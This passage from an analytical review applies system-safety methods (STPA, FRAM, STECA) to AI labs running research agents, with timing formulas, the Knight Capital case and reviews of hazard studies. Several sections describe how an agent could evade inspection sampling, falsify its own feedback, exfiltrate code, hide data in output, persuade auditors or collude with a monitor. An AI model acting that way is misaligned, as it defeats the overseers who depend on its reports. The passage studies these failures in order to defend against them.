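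Leveson's rule is that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. Operators of mechanical plant could once hear and feel the machinery, but after they moved to control rooms they saw only what a designer had thought to display. Leveson gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where an indicator showed that a valve had received power and operators took this to mean that the valve had moved. A researcher who reads an agent's summary of its own work is even further removed from the process, because the agent also produces the information used to monitor it.

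Agents can be good controllers where observation is concerned, though, because a program can read every line of a log, which no person will do. If a lab replaces a human supervisor with a monitoring agent, the biggest gain is probably in observation, and the biggest risk is probably that the agent has the wrong goal.

### Time and reviewing capacity

A controller can meet all four conditions and still be too late. Leveson deals with this when she describes active controls, meaning safeguards that have to do something in order to protect anyone. They must detect the problem, measure it, diagnose it and respond, and they must finish all of this before the loss occurs. For a lab it is convenient to divide up the time slightly differently:

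T(detect) + T(report) + T(decide) + T(act) < T(loss)

The four times on the left follow one another. T(detect) runs from the start of the dangerous activity until a person or program registers a sign of trouble. T(report) runs from then until the sign reaches a controller with the power to intervene, and T(decide) from then until that controller chooses what to do. T(act) runs from that decision until the process changes, which may be well after someone gives the command. The left side is the intervention latency, and the right side is the time from the start of the activity until the harm is done.

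In an invented example, a monitor scans the job records of the agent that launches training runs. It scans every 10 minutes, its alert takes 2 minutes to arrive, the researcher on duty needs 25 minutes to open it and decide, and the scheduler needs 3 minutes to end every job. In the worst case, 40 minutes pass before the jobs end. If the agent could copy a confidential dataset out of the cluster in 30 minutes, the control fails. Scanning twice as often saves only 5 minutes, and even continuous scanning would only cut the total to 30, which is still too late. The lab would have to shorten the researcher's 25 minutes, and it would know this only if it had measured each part separately.

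Carlucci and colleagues list a late command of this kind among their unsafe control actions, in which the safety staff order an instance of the agent killed after it has produced something harmful. They suggest that the organisation's approval procedure may have held up the command, or that the alert may have sat in a queue. The first delay lengthens T(decide) and the second lengthens T(report), so they need different fixes.

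Faster feedback is often less accurate. In the public water supply that Leveson describes, measuring leftover chlorine gives a quick hint of contamination, while analysing a water sample takes longer but is more accurate. An AI lab can also use both kinds of feedback, combining a quick automatic check with a slow, careful reading. When feedback will always come too late, control engineers predict what will be needed and act in advance. Barrett and colleagues doubt that people could predict a complex and very fast AI system well enough to do this.

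Review of code and experiments has to meet a second condition, which concerns capacity:

changes arriving per day × minutes per review ≤ reviewers × minutes each reviewer has per day

Suppose a lab's agents submit 400 changes a day, a proper review takes 20 minutes, and each of the lab's 10 reviewers has 6 hours a day for reviewing. They can properly review 180 changes a day, so the backlog grows by 220 a day. If the lab requires them to review all 400, they have 9 minutes for each. It would take experiments on attention and trust to find out how much more reviewers miss in 9 minutes than in 20. To review every change properly, the lab would need 23 reviewers, and more each time the agents sped up.

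A lab that fails the capacity condition will soon fail the timing condition too. After five working days, 1,100 changes are waiting, which is just over six days' work, and that wait adds to the time it takes to respond to any harmful change in the queue. Meeting the capacity condition exactly isn't enough, because changes arrive in bursts. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is four times the average length of a review when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and nineteen times at 95%.

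The 10 reviewers could instead review a random sample of the changes. If they choose 180 of the 400, any one harmful change has a 45% chance of getting a proper review. If a harmful project needs five separate changes, there is about a 95% chance that someone reviews at least one of them, but that reviewer still has to recognise what is wrong. Sampling also does little about a single change that causes damage as soon as it is merged.

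### Knight Capital, August 2012

Stock trading reached machine speed long before AI research did, so it offers a real case to set beside the invented ones. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the morning's events in an order against the firm, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

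According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, the firm installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. The function originally relied on a counter to stop when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and had not retested the function. So when flagged orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending new orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

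The program turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the program and an error in the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so this feedback began arriving almost an hour and a half before the first bad trade. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts or made them part of any control loop, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

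Senior staff quickly noticed a large position building up in one account when trading opened. Their monitoring tool depended entirely on someone watching it, did not display each account's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these came from. The technology team then searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, presumably because they suspected it. This triggered the old function on those servers too.

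In terms of the timing formula, staff spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and taking an action that made matters worse. A faster alarm after the opening would have changed little. The SEC found that staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Knight is a worrying precedent for AI labs because the process was easy to control in every respect except speed. The old function had no goal and hid nothing, and the firm could have cut it off at any time. However, a faulty trading system loses money from the first second, whereas a lab's training run may take days to produce anything dangerous. An agent with permission to delete files and an agent slowly biasing an evaluation leave people very different amounts of time to intervene, so an analyst has to estimate the time to loss separately for each hazard.

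### Taking people out of the fast loop

The most direct way to deal with the problem of speed is an automatic limit. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded limits on profit and loss, but Knight had nothing similar for the firm as a whole. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in under a second.

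An automatic limit cuts decision time to almost nothing. Passive controls protect simply by being there, so nobody has to detect or decide anything, and total response time no longer matters. Leveson's example is a high-power outlet behind a door, with the circuit running through the door so that opening it cuts the power. The nearest equivalents for an AI lab are a cluster with no network route to the outside, or an agent that never receives the passwords for production systems. These are less dependable than the door because they rely on software configuration, which an agent with enough access to the lab's infrastructure might be able to change.

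Automatic limits work best on things a program can count, such as money, computing time or the number of jobs running, and somebody has to choose the threshold in advance. It is hard to see what a program could count to catch an agent that subtly distorts the results of a safety test. The limiter is also a controller, so it can act on a false process model, as Google's quota program did. A lab should probably still have hard limits on everything countable, since they free its reviewers to work on problems that can't be counted.

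Delegation is the more traditional answer. Leveson notes that when information takes too long to reach the top, organisations commonly pass responsibility down to a level that gets it sooner. In a lab, a monitoring program might have the power to pause an agent, and the engineer on duty might have the power to shut down a whole project without asking anyone. Senior staff would write the rules beforehand, when they had time to think. A rule like that could have helped Knight. But the fastest controller at the bottom of an AI lab will often be another AI model, and then everything said about an agent's goal also applies to the monitor.

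An analyst can also treat the supervisors as a team, which is clearly right for the capacity formula because ten reviewers have ten times the minutes of one. But a single box labelled "reviewers" leaves out the ways teams fail. Leveson cites the French psychologist Jacques Leplat, who suggested that accidents are most likely where two controllers share a process or control neighbouring processes. In his example from an iron and steel plant, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each was waiting for the other to repair it. A Milstar satellite was lost partly because nobody tested the software with the real flight data, as each group of developers thought another group was doing so.

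Knight's 97 emails also went to a group. The SEC does not say that people ignored them because each expected someone else to respond, though that is a common failure. An analyst who models a team as one box therefore also has to record who in the team takes each alert, and how the others find out that someone has taken it. Barrett and colleagues leave controllers that combine people and AI to future work, but most labs will probably end up with such controllers.

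### When the process works against its controls

Control engineers have always had to deal with speed, but they have less experience with a process that tries to evade its controls. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this problem with FRAM, which assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption, and none of the hazards they found with FRAM depends on such an agent.

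Suppose a lab closely inspects one agent job in ten, and an agent makes serious errors in 100 of its jobs. If the errors are accidents, the inspectors will find about 10 of them and soon know that something is wrong. If the agent can predict which jobs they will inspect, it can confine the errors to the others, and the inspectors will find none. The lab's diagram and inspection rate are the same in both cases. A safeguard's record against accidents is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent.

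STPA partly addresses this problem. Leveson and Thomas extend it to security by having analysts also ask, wherever they write loss scenarios, how an adversary could bring them about. The adversary might inject a false command, fake or tamper with feedback, or intercept a message. In their aircraft example, an attacker fakes the wheel-speed signal so that the automatic brake does not engage on landing, or blocks the brake command itself. Analysts can easily ask similar questions about the agent that launches training runs, such as whether it could alter the scheduler's records, delay a stop order until its work had finished, or attach an old approval to a new dataset. They can do this without settling whether the agent has bad intentions.

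The aircraft's attacker comes from outside the system, and the brake cannot deceive anyone. In a lab where the controlled process is an agent that may be deceptive, that agent also produces the feedback and receives the commands. Encrypting the channel doesn't help if the agent sends false reports. The lab needs a source of information that the agent cannot write to, which is harder to arrange as agents take over more of the lab's infrastructure.

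The security questions also help an analyst find where an adversary could interfere, but they don't predict how inventive it will be. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents found new ways to game the score after the researchers had patched the old ones, and there is no reason to think these agents were trying to escape control. An analyst can repeat the analysis after every surprise, but a constraint that holds whatever the agent tries is better where one exists, which is another argument for passive controls.

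A more optimistic reply is that people already control things more capable than themselves. Barrett and colleagues point out that analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive directs thousands of people who together know and can do far more. They concede that AI may differ in speed, in how hard it pushes towards its objective, and in how far it can scale up deception. The analogy is also weak because a chief executive benefits from employees having different interests and being willing to report one another, while thousands of copies of one model may have no such differences.

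At its most extreme, the objection is that nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI, so drawing control structures for it might seem pointless. Barrett and colleagues reply that the exercise could still show designers that their system is uncontrollable and that they shouldn't build it. This is reasonable, but an analyst can always add another monitor and another arrow to the diagram, and the notation allows control structures that would never work. The analysis would reveal the problem only if it included honest estimates of the AI's abilities and of the time to loss.

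### Variable technology and changing structures

FRAM also assumes that technology varies little, unlike people, who may be hurried one day and careful the next. Carlucci and colleagues had to set this assumption aside for AI agents, which may respond to the same request with quite different code. They suggest that FRAM may need a formal extension for activities that are neither human nor technological in the traditional sense.

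This is probably the easiest of the assumptions to repair. STPA doesn't depend on it, since an analyst lists an unsafe control action whether it happens daily or once in ten years. The STPA handbook treats human controllers like any other component, so the method already deals with unpredictable controllers. A lab can also measure how much an agent's results vary by giving it the same task a thousand times, which it could never do with an engineer. But the measurements hold only for the model the lab tested, and labs replace their models.

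That leads to the assumption that a control structure stays the same long enough for someone to draw it. STAMP's theory doesn't assume this. Leveson writes that control structures always change, especially those with people in them, and that physical devices change more slowly and predictably. She uses Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for when one part of a system changes but the parts that depend on it do not. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from its predecessor but kept the earlier rocket's guidance software, and it was lost shortly after launch.

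In an AI lab, the technology is the part that changes quickly. Carlucci and colleagues describe a lab that upgrades its agent while its monitors are still calibrated to the old one, which opens a gap in a single day. They also describe a slower change, in which staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and leave the review requirements alone while the number of changes grows. Each decision is sensible, but they all weaken control.

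Analysts may struggle to keep up with changes in the pipeline. Google's STPA analyses each took a few engineer-weeks. If a lab replaced its main model every month, an analysis could easily describe an agent that was out of use before anyone read it. An agent that divides its work among other agents also creates new controllers within a single day, and a diagram drawn that morning would not include them.

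Part of the remedy is to draw functions instead of individual agents. A box for "whatever launches training runs" and its constraints still apply when the model changes, but the assumptions behind the analysis, such as how fast the agent works or which tricks it is capable of, may no longer hold. Leveson recommends recording such assumptions so that people can tell when they stop being true. Her example is the heart pacemaker, whose designers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed. When doctors began to give pacemakers to children, the hazard analysis needed revisiting. A lab could record the assumptions its safeguards depend on and require staff to check them before a new model gets access to anything important.

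Leveson also accepts that managing a system safely may mean restricting the kinds of change it can undergo. A lab could forbid agents to create other agents or pass on permissions except through a program that registers each new controller and applies the existing limits to it. This might reduce performance somewhat, as a fixed sequence of steps did in the weak-to-strong experiment, though nobody has measured the effect of a lighter restriction like this one.

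## First hazard analyses of advanced AI systems

Researchers began applying these methods to advanced AI before any lab had an automated pipeline. They first analyzed fictional systems, and later real products and plausible scenarios. In all of this work, a few people reasoned from documents, interviews and diagrams, without observing an AI agent at work inside a lab.

### Imagined general AI

Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, asked what human factors research could offer the designers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Their example was Prometheus, a fictional AI from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the story, a secretive team builds Prometheus, which redesigns itself until it is far more capable than they are. The team then uses it to gain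 power over the world.

Salmon and his co-authors considered fifteen categories of human factors methods and judged that all of them could contribute to AGI design, although some would need extending. This is a weak test, because judging that a method could contribute is much easier than using it to find a hazard. The review also doesn't help a lab choose between the methods, since all of them passed.

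Some of the same researchers also reviewed 16 articles on the dangers of AGI and sorted the dangers into six categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) lists these categories, which include AGI that removes itself from human control, AGI with unsafe goals and AGI that people manage badly. The reviewers criticized the scarcity of formal models for forecasting these risks, so they set out to use such models themselves.

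In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) used two methods to look for risks in an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. In the first, the analyst maps how the system's purposes depend on its functions and equipment, then supposes that each item on the map fails. In the second, the analyst maps how information flows through the system, then supposes that the connections are cut.

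They found five categories of risk: poor performance, goals that don't match people's, superintelligence, over-control, and enfeeblement (usually meaning that people lose abilities by relying on a machine). They thought existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks, but concluded that conventional safety management had never dealt with mismatched goals or superintelligence. They called for new controls on AGI developers, inside the AGI, and in the wider system around it.

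*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of analysis to an imagined AGI called MILTON, which manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. The government owns MILTON and wants it to make the roads safe, efficient, environmentally sustainable and economical. MILTON directs self-driving cars, electronic signs and surveillance systems, while some people still drive themselves. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

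The researchers drew networks of 5 main tasks, 33 actors (from the police to smartphone apps) and 41 kinds of information. They then broke the links one at a time and asked what would go wrong if certain information didn't get through. For example, if MILTON's plans don't reach its human controllers, the controllers can't tell whether it is about to do something they would forbid.

They counted 363 risks. About half concerned safety and 132 concerned efficiency, with some concerning both. Only 21 involved MILTON escaping human control, and 3 involved it trying to preserve itself. The researchers say that modelling a specific system also revealed risks that earlier work on AGI had missed. Their main example is damage to public relations, which 73 of the risks could cause. If MILTON doesn't tell the public how well it is doing, people may stop trusting it and have it removed.

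The total of 363 risks means less than it seems to, because each risk is roughly one piece of information failing to travel along one link, and dividing the tasks more finely would have produced more of them. Many entries are also unsurprising, such as congestion when MILTON lacks information about the state of the traffic. One researcher broke the links, a second reviewed the results, and the rest of the team then agreed on them. Nobody outside the team validated the findings, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

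The method also has no step for information that arrives but is false, a gap that matters for AI agents. It covers only information that doesn't arrive. McLean and colleagues do suggest that MILTON might hide figures that make it look bad, but a system that sent false figures would leave every link on the diagram intact.

The researchers concluded that MILTON, an imagined system, would probably have no direct connection to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so it would have to influence them through apps and social media. They noticed that it could use the same channels to mislead people, perhaps with a campaign to get human drivers off the roads. The designers of a real traffic system could check for this kind of deception. But the study can't show how likely it is, because the researchers invented the channels, the goals and the AI's abilities.

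### Three real AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to AI that people were already building or using. They studied a Dutch model that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a Canadian program that learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin doses, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. They consulted people who worked on the systems. For the image generators, they also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

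The researchers found that STPA needed only a few adaptations. One was to count losses of privacy, creativity and diversity as well as injury and wasted time. Many of the loss scenarios came from gaps between teams. For instance, the developers of an image generator often use a dataset that another group collected, and have no channel for telling that group about problems with it.

The sepsis model shows that a control structure can depend on workplace rules as much as on software. If doctors are free to ignore the alert, it is feedback for their decisions, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software is controlling the doctors and the analyst has to draw the arrow the other way. An AI code reviewer in a lab is likewise an adviser or a controller, depending on whether engineers can overrule it.

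Rismani and her co-authors drew on their experience to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. They say it helps analysts consider the whole system, include social harms, trace each harm to someone who can prevent it, and monitor new hazards as the system changes.

The evidence for these benefits is mostly the researchers' own experience. The lead author carried out the analyses, then checked them against the literature and with subject experts. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline, and the researchers used their feedback to make its language clearer, but this trial doesn't show whether the students found the right hazards. None of the three systems was an AI agent of the kind that works in a research pipeline, though the researchers expected their approach to help with those too. They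 also warned that someone could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design.

### An agent with access to a company's secrets

In June 2025, Mylius analyzed a system much closer to an automated research pipeline. In his scenario, an AI company uses an agent for internal research. The agent plans and runs experiments, can read and change code that contains valuable secrets, and can browse the web. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the danger is that it will send the code outside the company.

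Mylius took the scenario from a safety case that Korbak and colleagues had sketched earlier that year. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Theirs comes from AI control, a field in which researchers design safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to deceive people. In STPA, "control" has a broader meaning.

He lists six losses, all to the company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, compliance with the law, and the ability to operate. He notes that a full analysis might also include losses to others, such as damage to national security. An analyst who works back from the company's losses has no reason to look for hazards that hurt only outsiders.

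The analysis assumes 18 hazards from an existing threat model, and Mylius lists four of them. The agent might send sensitive data to outsiders, set up unauthorised communication channels, hide data in harmless-looking output, or create weaknesses in the company's systems that allow later theft. He analyses the first.

Mylius names the agent as the cause in all four hazards, although the handbook advises leaving causes out of hazards. A broader wording, such as "Sensitive code leaves the company", would also have covered a careless employee or a faulty program that copies files to the wrong place. Mylius had a good reason to narrow the analysis, since he wanted to examine one threat, but a lab that copied his hazards would need to widen the list.

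Mylius's control structure covers the whole company but not the internet. It includes the developer who gives the agent work, the team that maintains the safeguards, automated monitors, a human auditor who inspects suspicious results, and the software that passes work between them. One monitor is a separate copy of the agent, and Mylius notes that it might collude with the agent. The analysis covers the agent's daily use but not the earlier design and testing of the safeguards.

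He then asks the four STPA questions about each control action. For example, the safeguards team can shut the agent down. This causes trouble if they don't do it when code is leaking, do it when nothing has happened, do it too late, or keep the agent off long after they have dealt with the problem. Mylius traces four unsafe control actions back to possible causes, including these three:

| Unsafe control action | How it could happen | What the company lacks |
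|---|---|---|
| The team shuts the agent down too late | The company is under pressure to finish important research, so the team keeps the agent running and watches it more closely | Security staff with the authority to overrule research leaders |
| A command to clear the agent's memory doesn't fully work | The reset function has a bug | A check that the memory is really gone |
| The human auditor's feedback labels a malicious piece of work as trustworthy | The agent has persuaded the auditor | A second check on the auditor's decisions |

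The late shutdown is the best example of an organisational cause. The team has detected the attempt to steal code and can stop the agent, but it believes that closer monitoring will be enough. A better detector wouldn't help, because the delay comes from people deciding what to do. Mylius doesn't estimate how long a shutdown can safely be delayed, so a company can't use his analysis to judge whether its own approval procedure is fast enough.

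The memory problem resembles the valve indicator at Three Mile Island, because the software sends a command and proceeds as if the command had worked. The persuaded auditor problem occurs only when the agent's arguments reach an auditor open to persuasion. An engineer who tested only the communication software would find nothing wrong with it.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. By unstructured analysis he means the workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting that AI companies mention in their published safety frameworks. The organisational causes he found make the claim plausible, since engineers thinking about a model's abilities may not ask who can overrule the head of research. But someone at a workshop could easily raise the same point, and Mylius didn't hold a workshop. He compared his results only with the safety case sketch,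 which its authors hadn't tried to make exhaustive. He also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

His claim about traceability is better supported, because a reader can follow each of his examples from the cause to the loss. He also shows how a company could build a safety case from an STPA. The claim that the agent is safe to use would rest on claims that the company has prevented each loss. Those would rest on claims about hazards, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, with evidence supporting the lowest-level claims. Staff could also use the control structure during an emergency, or as the starting point for a CAST investigation.

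He argues for using language models but reports no trial of one. He says the advantage of splitting the work into small tasks applies to any systematic method, so it isn't a reason to choose STPA in particular.

Mylius recommends that companies run a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare their findings with what current techniques have found, and record the cost. He estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough STPA within a few weeks. This may be optimistic, since Thomas and Van Houdt want a facilitator who typically has years of experience. The pilot would still provide a comparison with current techniques, which his own study lacks.

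### Prompts for analysts

Analysts using STPA look for false process models, but the method doesn't list what people tend to get wrong about AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues tried to fill this gap in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025, revised February 2026). They took a simple loop in which people control a system that contains an AI. At each point in the loop, they asked which characteristics of AI, such as deception, frequent updates or inner workings that nobody understands, could cause trouble.

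The result is a table of prompts for the last step of STPA. An analyst reads it from the hazard back to the characteristic of AI behind it. Someone designing regulations can read it in the other direction to see what harm a characteristic might cause. Some prompts are about people, such as whether a company or government might relax its safety rules after avoiding accidents only by luck.

In the worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag any that suggest a bomb plot. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody identifies. Supervisors can choose terms that the agent must flag, and they check its work by sampling both flagged and unflagged conversations.

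For one prompt, the analyst imagines that the AI understands the system better than its controllers do and has found its own way to meet the safety constraint. Here, the agent might find patterns that predict a plot better than the supervisors' terms do, and start using them to flag conversations. A supervisor reading the samples would see unflagged conversations that contain the chosen terms, naturally conclude that the agent is failing, and order it to return to the list, which would make the agency more likely to miss a plot. The supervisor would be responding sensibly to accurate feedback, but with the wrong model of the agent.

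This prompt is useful because most analysts would probably think first of a supervisor who trusts a bad agent too much. It also suggests a remedy, which is for the agency to compare the agent's flags with plots it learns about from other sources. The example already includes this form of feedback, but such plots are presumably rare and the comparison would be slow. In an AI lab, the same prompt could lead an analyst to ask what happens if an agent replaces a required test with one it has found to work better.

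Barrett and colleagues report that the prompts were straightforward to apply and that many fitted the example, but they had written the prompts and invented the agency's system themselves. It is an open question whether the prompts help other people. A simple experiment could answer it by giving the table to half of a group of analysts.

The prompts' narrow scope is a bigger problem for AI labs. They cover people controlling one AI system during normal operation. The paper leaves out AI systems acting as controllers, groups of interacting agents, AI that changes its own training, and the managers and regulators above the controller. An automated research pipeline may have all of these.

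*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) is another possible source of prompts. Bellay and his colleagues looked for equivalents in AI agents of twelve well-known causes of human error. Their equivalent of fatigue is a task that needs more context than the agent can process, which may make the agent lose track of earlier safety instructions. Their equivalent of pressure is an agent putting speed ahead of accuracy. These equivalents might help someone adapt HFACS, whose categories assume human workers, but Bellay and his colleagues didn't use them in a hazard analysis.

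### The missing comparison

Barrett and colleagues cite Mylius as finding that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, and they treat his study as a demonstration of STPA's value for AI. But Mylius compared STPA only with a sketch, so the citation adds no new evidence. Elsewhere, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their framework with any alternative and that no method they know of is guaranteed to find every hazard.

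None of these studies had a second group analyse the same system with a different method. In 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to one description of a lab, but an ordinary workshop wasn't among them. None of the studies used blind analysts. The people who made the findings also judged how useful they were, and in several cases had developed the method too. No one later checked which of the predicted problems had occurred, and for MILTON such a check is impossible.

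The two STPA studies of loss of control are also not fully independent. Barrett and colleagues thank Mylius for sharing his experience, and Mylius thanks John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, for reviewing his work. Such ties are normal in a small field, but they make the studies' agreement about STPA's value weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

A fair comparison of STPA with a workshop would not cost much. Two groups of safety staff could get the same description of a lab and the same number of hours, with one group using STPA and the other holding a workshop. Reviewers would then judge all the findings without knowing which group had produced each one. The hours must be equal because Mylius did his analysis as a fellowship project, and a workshop group with that much time would also find more. Ideally, the reviewers would compare the findings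 with confidential records of incidents at the lab, as the FAA's study did with aircraft.

The accident at OpenAI in July 2026 allows a rougher check of Mylius's scenarios, because he had published them about a year earlier. Investigators could count how many of the accident's causes he had listed and how many he had missed. They would need both counts, because a long enough list of scenarios will match part of almost any accident.

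## Three methods applied to one model of an AI lab

Mylius used one method to examine one threat. In June 2026, a month before the accident at OpenAI, Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to a much larger part of an AI lab, including the coding agent, the engineers who direct it, the people and programs that monitor it, and the policies they all work under. Their study is the closest anyone has come to testing whether safety engineering can find control failures in an automated research pipeline. It is a short workshop paper with long appendices, and the appendix tables sometimes support its claims less well than the main text suggests.

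### A typical lab, put together from public documents

Experts use "loss of control" for anything from a brief deviation from intended behaviour to a permanent end to human oversight. Carlucci and colleagues use a narrower definition, which depends on whether people can still correct or stop the agent's changes in time. Under this definition, a lab can lose control without the agent trying to escape or anyone outside noticing. Ordinary bugs and security failures count only if they plausibly make the agent's changes harder to control, which keeps the analysis from becoming a general review of the lab's software.

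The researchers modeled a generic AI lab, rather than a particular company, using documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, current laws, and research on AI control. The most important documents were safety frameworks, in which companies explain how they will assess and limit the most serious risks from their models. Anthropic published the first, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

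The generic lab is fairly well defended. Besides reviewing the agents' code and monitoring their activity, it limits how much data can leave employees' devices, requires more than one person to approve access to the most sensitive material, and keeps at least some agents in sandboxes. These safeguards make the analysis more informative, because the analysts can't attribute every hazard to a missing safeguard. But if real labs are less careful than their documents suggest, the model overstates how well defended they are.

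All six losses in the analysis are losses to the company, as in Mylius's study. The researchers focus on theft of intellectual property and on loss of human control over the lab's infrastructure and code. They consider loss of control the most distinctive risk of using agents internally, since it can build up without any dramatic event. They also accept that the company's perspective understates the stakes, because the theft of a model would lose the lab money but may harm everyone else much more.

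They first considered estimating the probability of losing control. SaferAI, where one of them works, had made such estimates for cyberattacks, for which analysts have a standard list of attack steps and decades of data. Nobody has either for loss of control, and no catastrophic case has occurred. They also rejected fault trees and similar techniques, which look for a failed part or a triggering event, because a gradual loss of control may involve neither.

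### STECA and the duties without owners

Fleming (2015), in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, introduced STECA so that engineers could find hazards in a "concept of operations", an early document describing how people intend to run a system, before making design decisions that were expensive to undo. The analyst identifies whether each statement in the document describes a controller, a controlled process, or a channel for commands or feedback. These pieces form control loops, and the loops form a control structure. The analyst then looks for safety responsibilities that nobody holds or that conflict with other goals, loops with missing parts, and controllers that could give inconsistent commands.

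In *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, Fleming and Leveson (2015) tried the method on an American plan for aircraft to follow precise computed paths through space and time. The plan made air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart and for keeping each one on its path. If two paths conflict, a controller who brings an aircraft back onto its path may steer it towards another aircraft. They concluded that keeping aircraft apart must take precedence, and that separation alerts must be more prominent on the screen.

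An earlier conventional analysis of the same plan gave "human error" as the cause of a comparable hazard, which is of little help to a designer. The comparison favours STECA, but STECA's developers made the comparison and chose the examples. Urano's *Deriving safety constraints for integration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* later applies STECA to plans for admitting drones to American airspace. The method therefore has a small record in aviation, which is very different from an AI lab.

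AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public documents and analysed it in two passes. The first pass used only company documents and laws in force. The researchers marked each part of the control structure as stated, implied or absent, and didn't fill in what was absent, except for practices so common in the industry that their omission from the documents means little. In the second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside research, journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and judged each one met, violated or unknown. Every "unknown" became something they wanted labs to disclose. The paper doesn't say how many requirements received each verdict, so readers can't tell how often the outside evidence contradicted the companies.

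In the first pass, the researchers identified 15 controllers: five AI systems, such as the monitor and an automated code reviewer; four pieces of infrastructure, such as the sandbox; and six human roles. A table lists 21 control relationships, with the controller, its action, the process it acts on and the feedback it gets. The researchers identified about 50 gaps from this table.

Close to the agent, the documents are detailed, and most of the gaps concern whether a control is fast or large enough, such as whether a monitoring delay of about half an hour is short enough for a quick agent. Higher up, more basic information is missing. Four control actions have no named owner:

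- keeping the policy on what the agent may access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the lab's internal use of its models, and sending summaries to the state of California;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model that staff no longer trust;
- reporting serious incidents to the regulator.

The automatic controls have a similar gap. For example, the lab has a program that blocks commands outside a permitted list, but the documents don't say who writes the list. If nobody looks at the list as a whole, it can grow through reasonable additions until it permits almost anything. Code reviewers are unlikely to notice, because they see one change at a time.

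The study also found that a named executive, the safety officer, can approve temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but that nobody has the matching power to cut back a model's use. If so, staff in an emergency might first have to find out who is allowed to decide, which would add to the intervention latency. But the study's own table weakens this finding, because it also gives the safety officer decisions about scaling, which include authorising or *restricting* the scope of deployment. The officer therefore appears able to narrow deployment as a planned decision. The documents don't name anyone who can pull a model back quickly after something has gone wrong, which is a smaller gap than the paper describes but still a serious one.

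The table also shows no publicly documented feedback channel for either of the safety officer's decisions, a problem the main text doesn't discuss. The officer may well get daily briefings, but an outsider can't tell how he or she would learn that approving a model early had been a mistake.

The researchers acknowledge that a duty with no publicly named owner may still have one inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment while it built new safeguards, so someone there evidently had the power to pause it. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, but this does not settle who within the company decides.

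Two of the four duties come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the researchers expect legal duties to be verifiable from outside. But the law gives these duties to the developer as a company and doesn't require it to name an official. The developer also sends its summaries of internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, so that office can check whether a summary has arrived, but the public can't.

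The result also depends on which documents the analysts read. The study's listed sources don't include the separate framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 for complying with California's AI safety law. That framework describes how the company would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anyone trying to identify who is responsible for incident reporting would need to include it.

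### STPA and the late stop command

For the STPA, the researchers reduced the lab to three controllers. A safety and security team and a software engineer both control the coding agent, and the agent controls the company's codebase. They identified eight hazards, which in plain words are:

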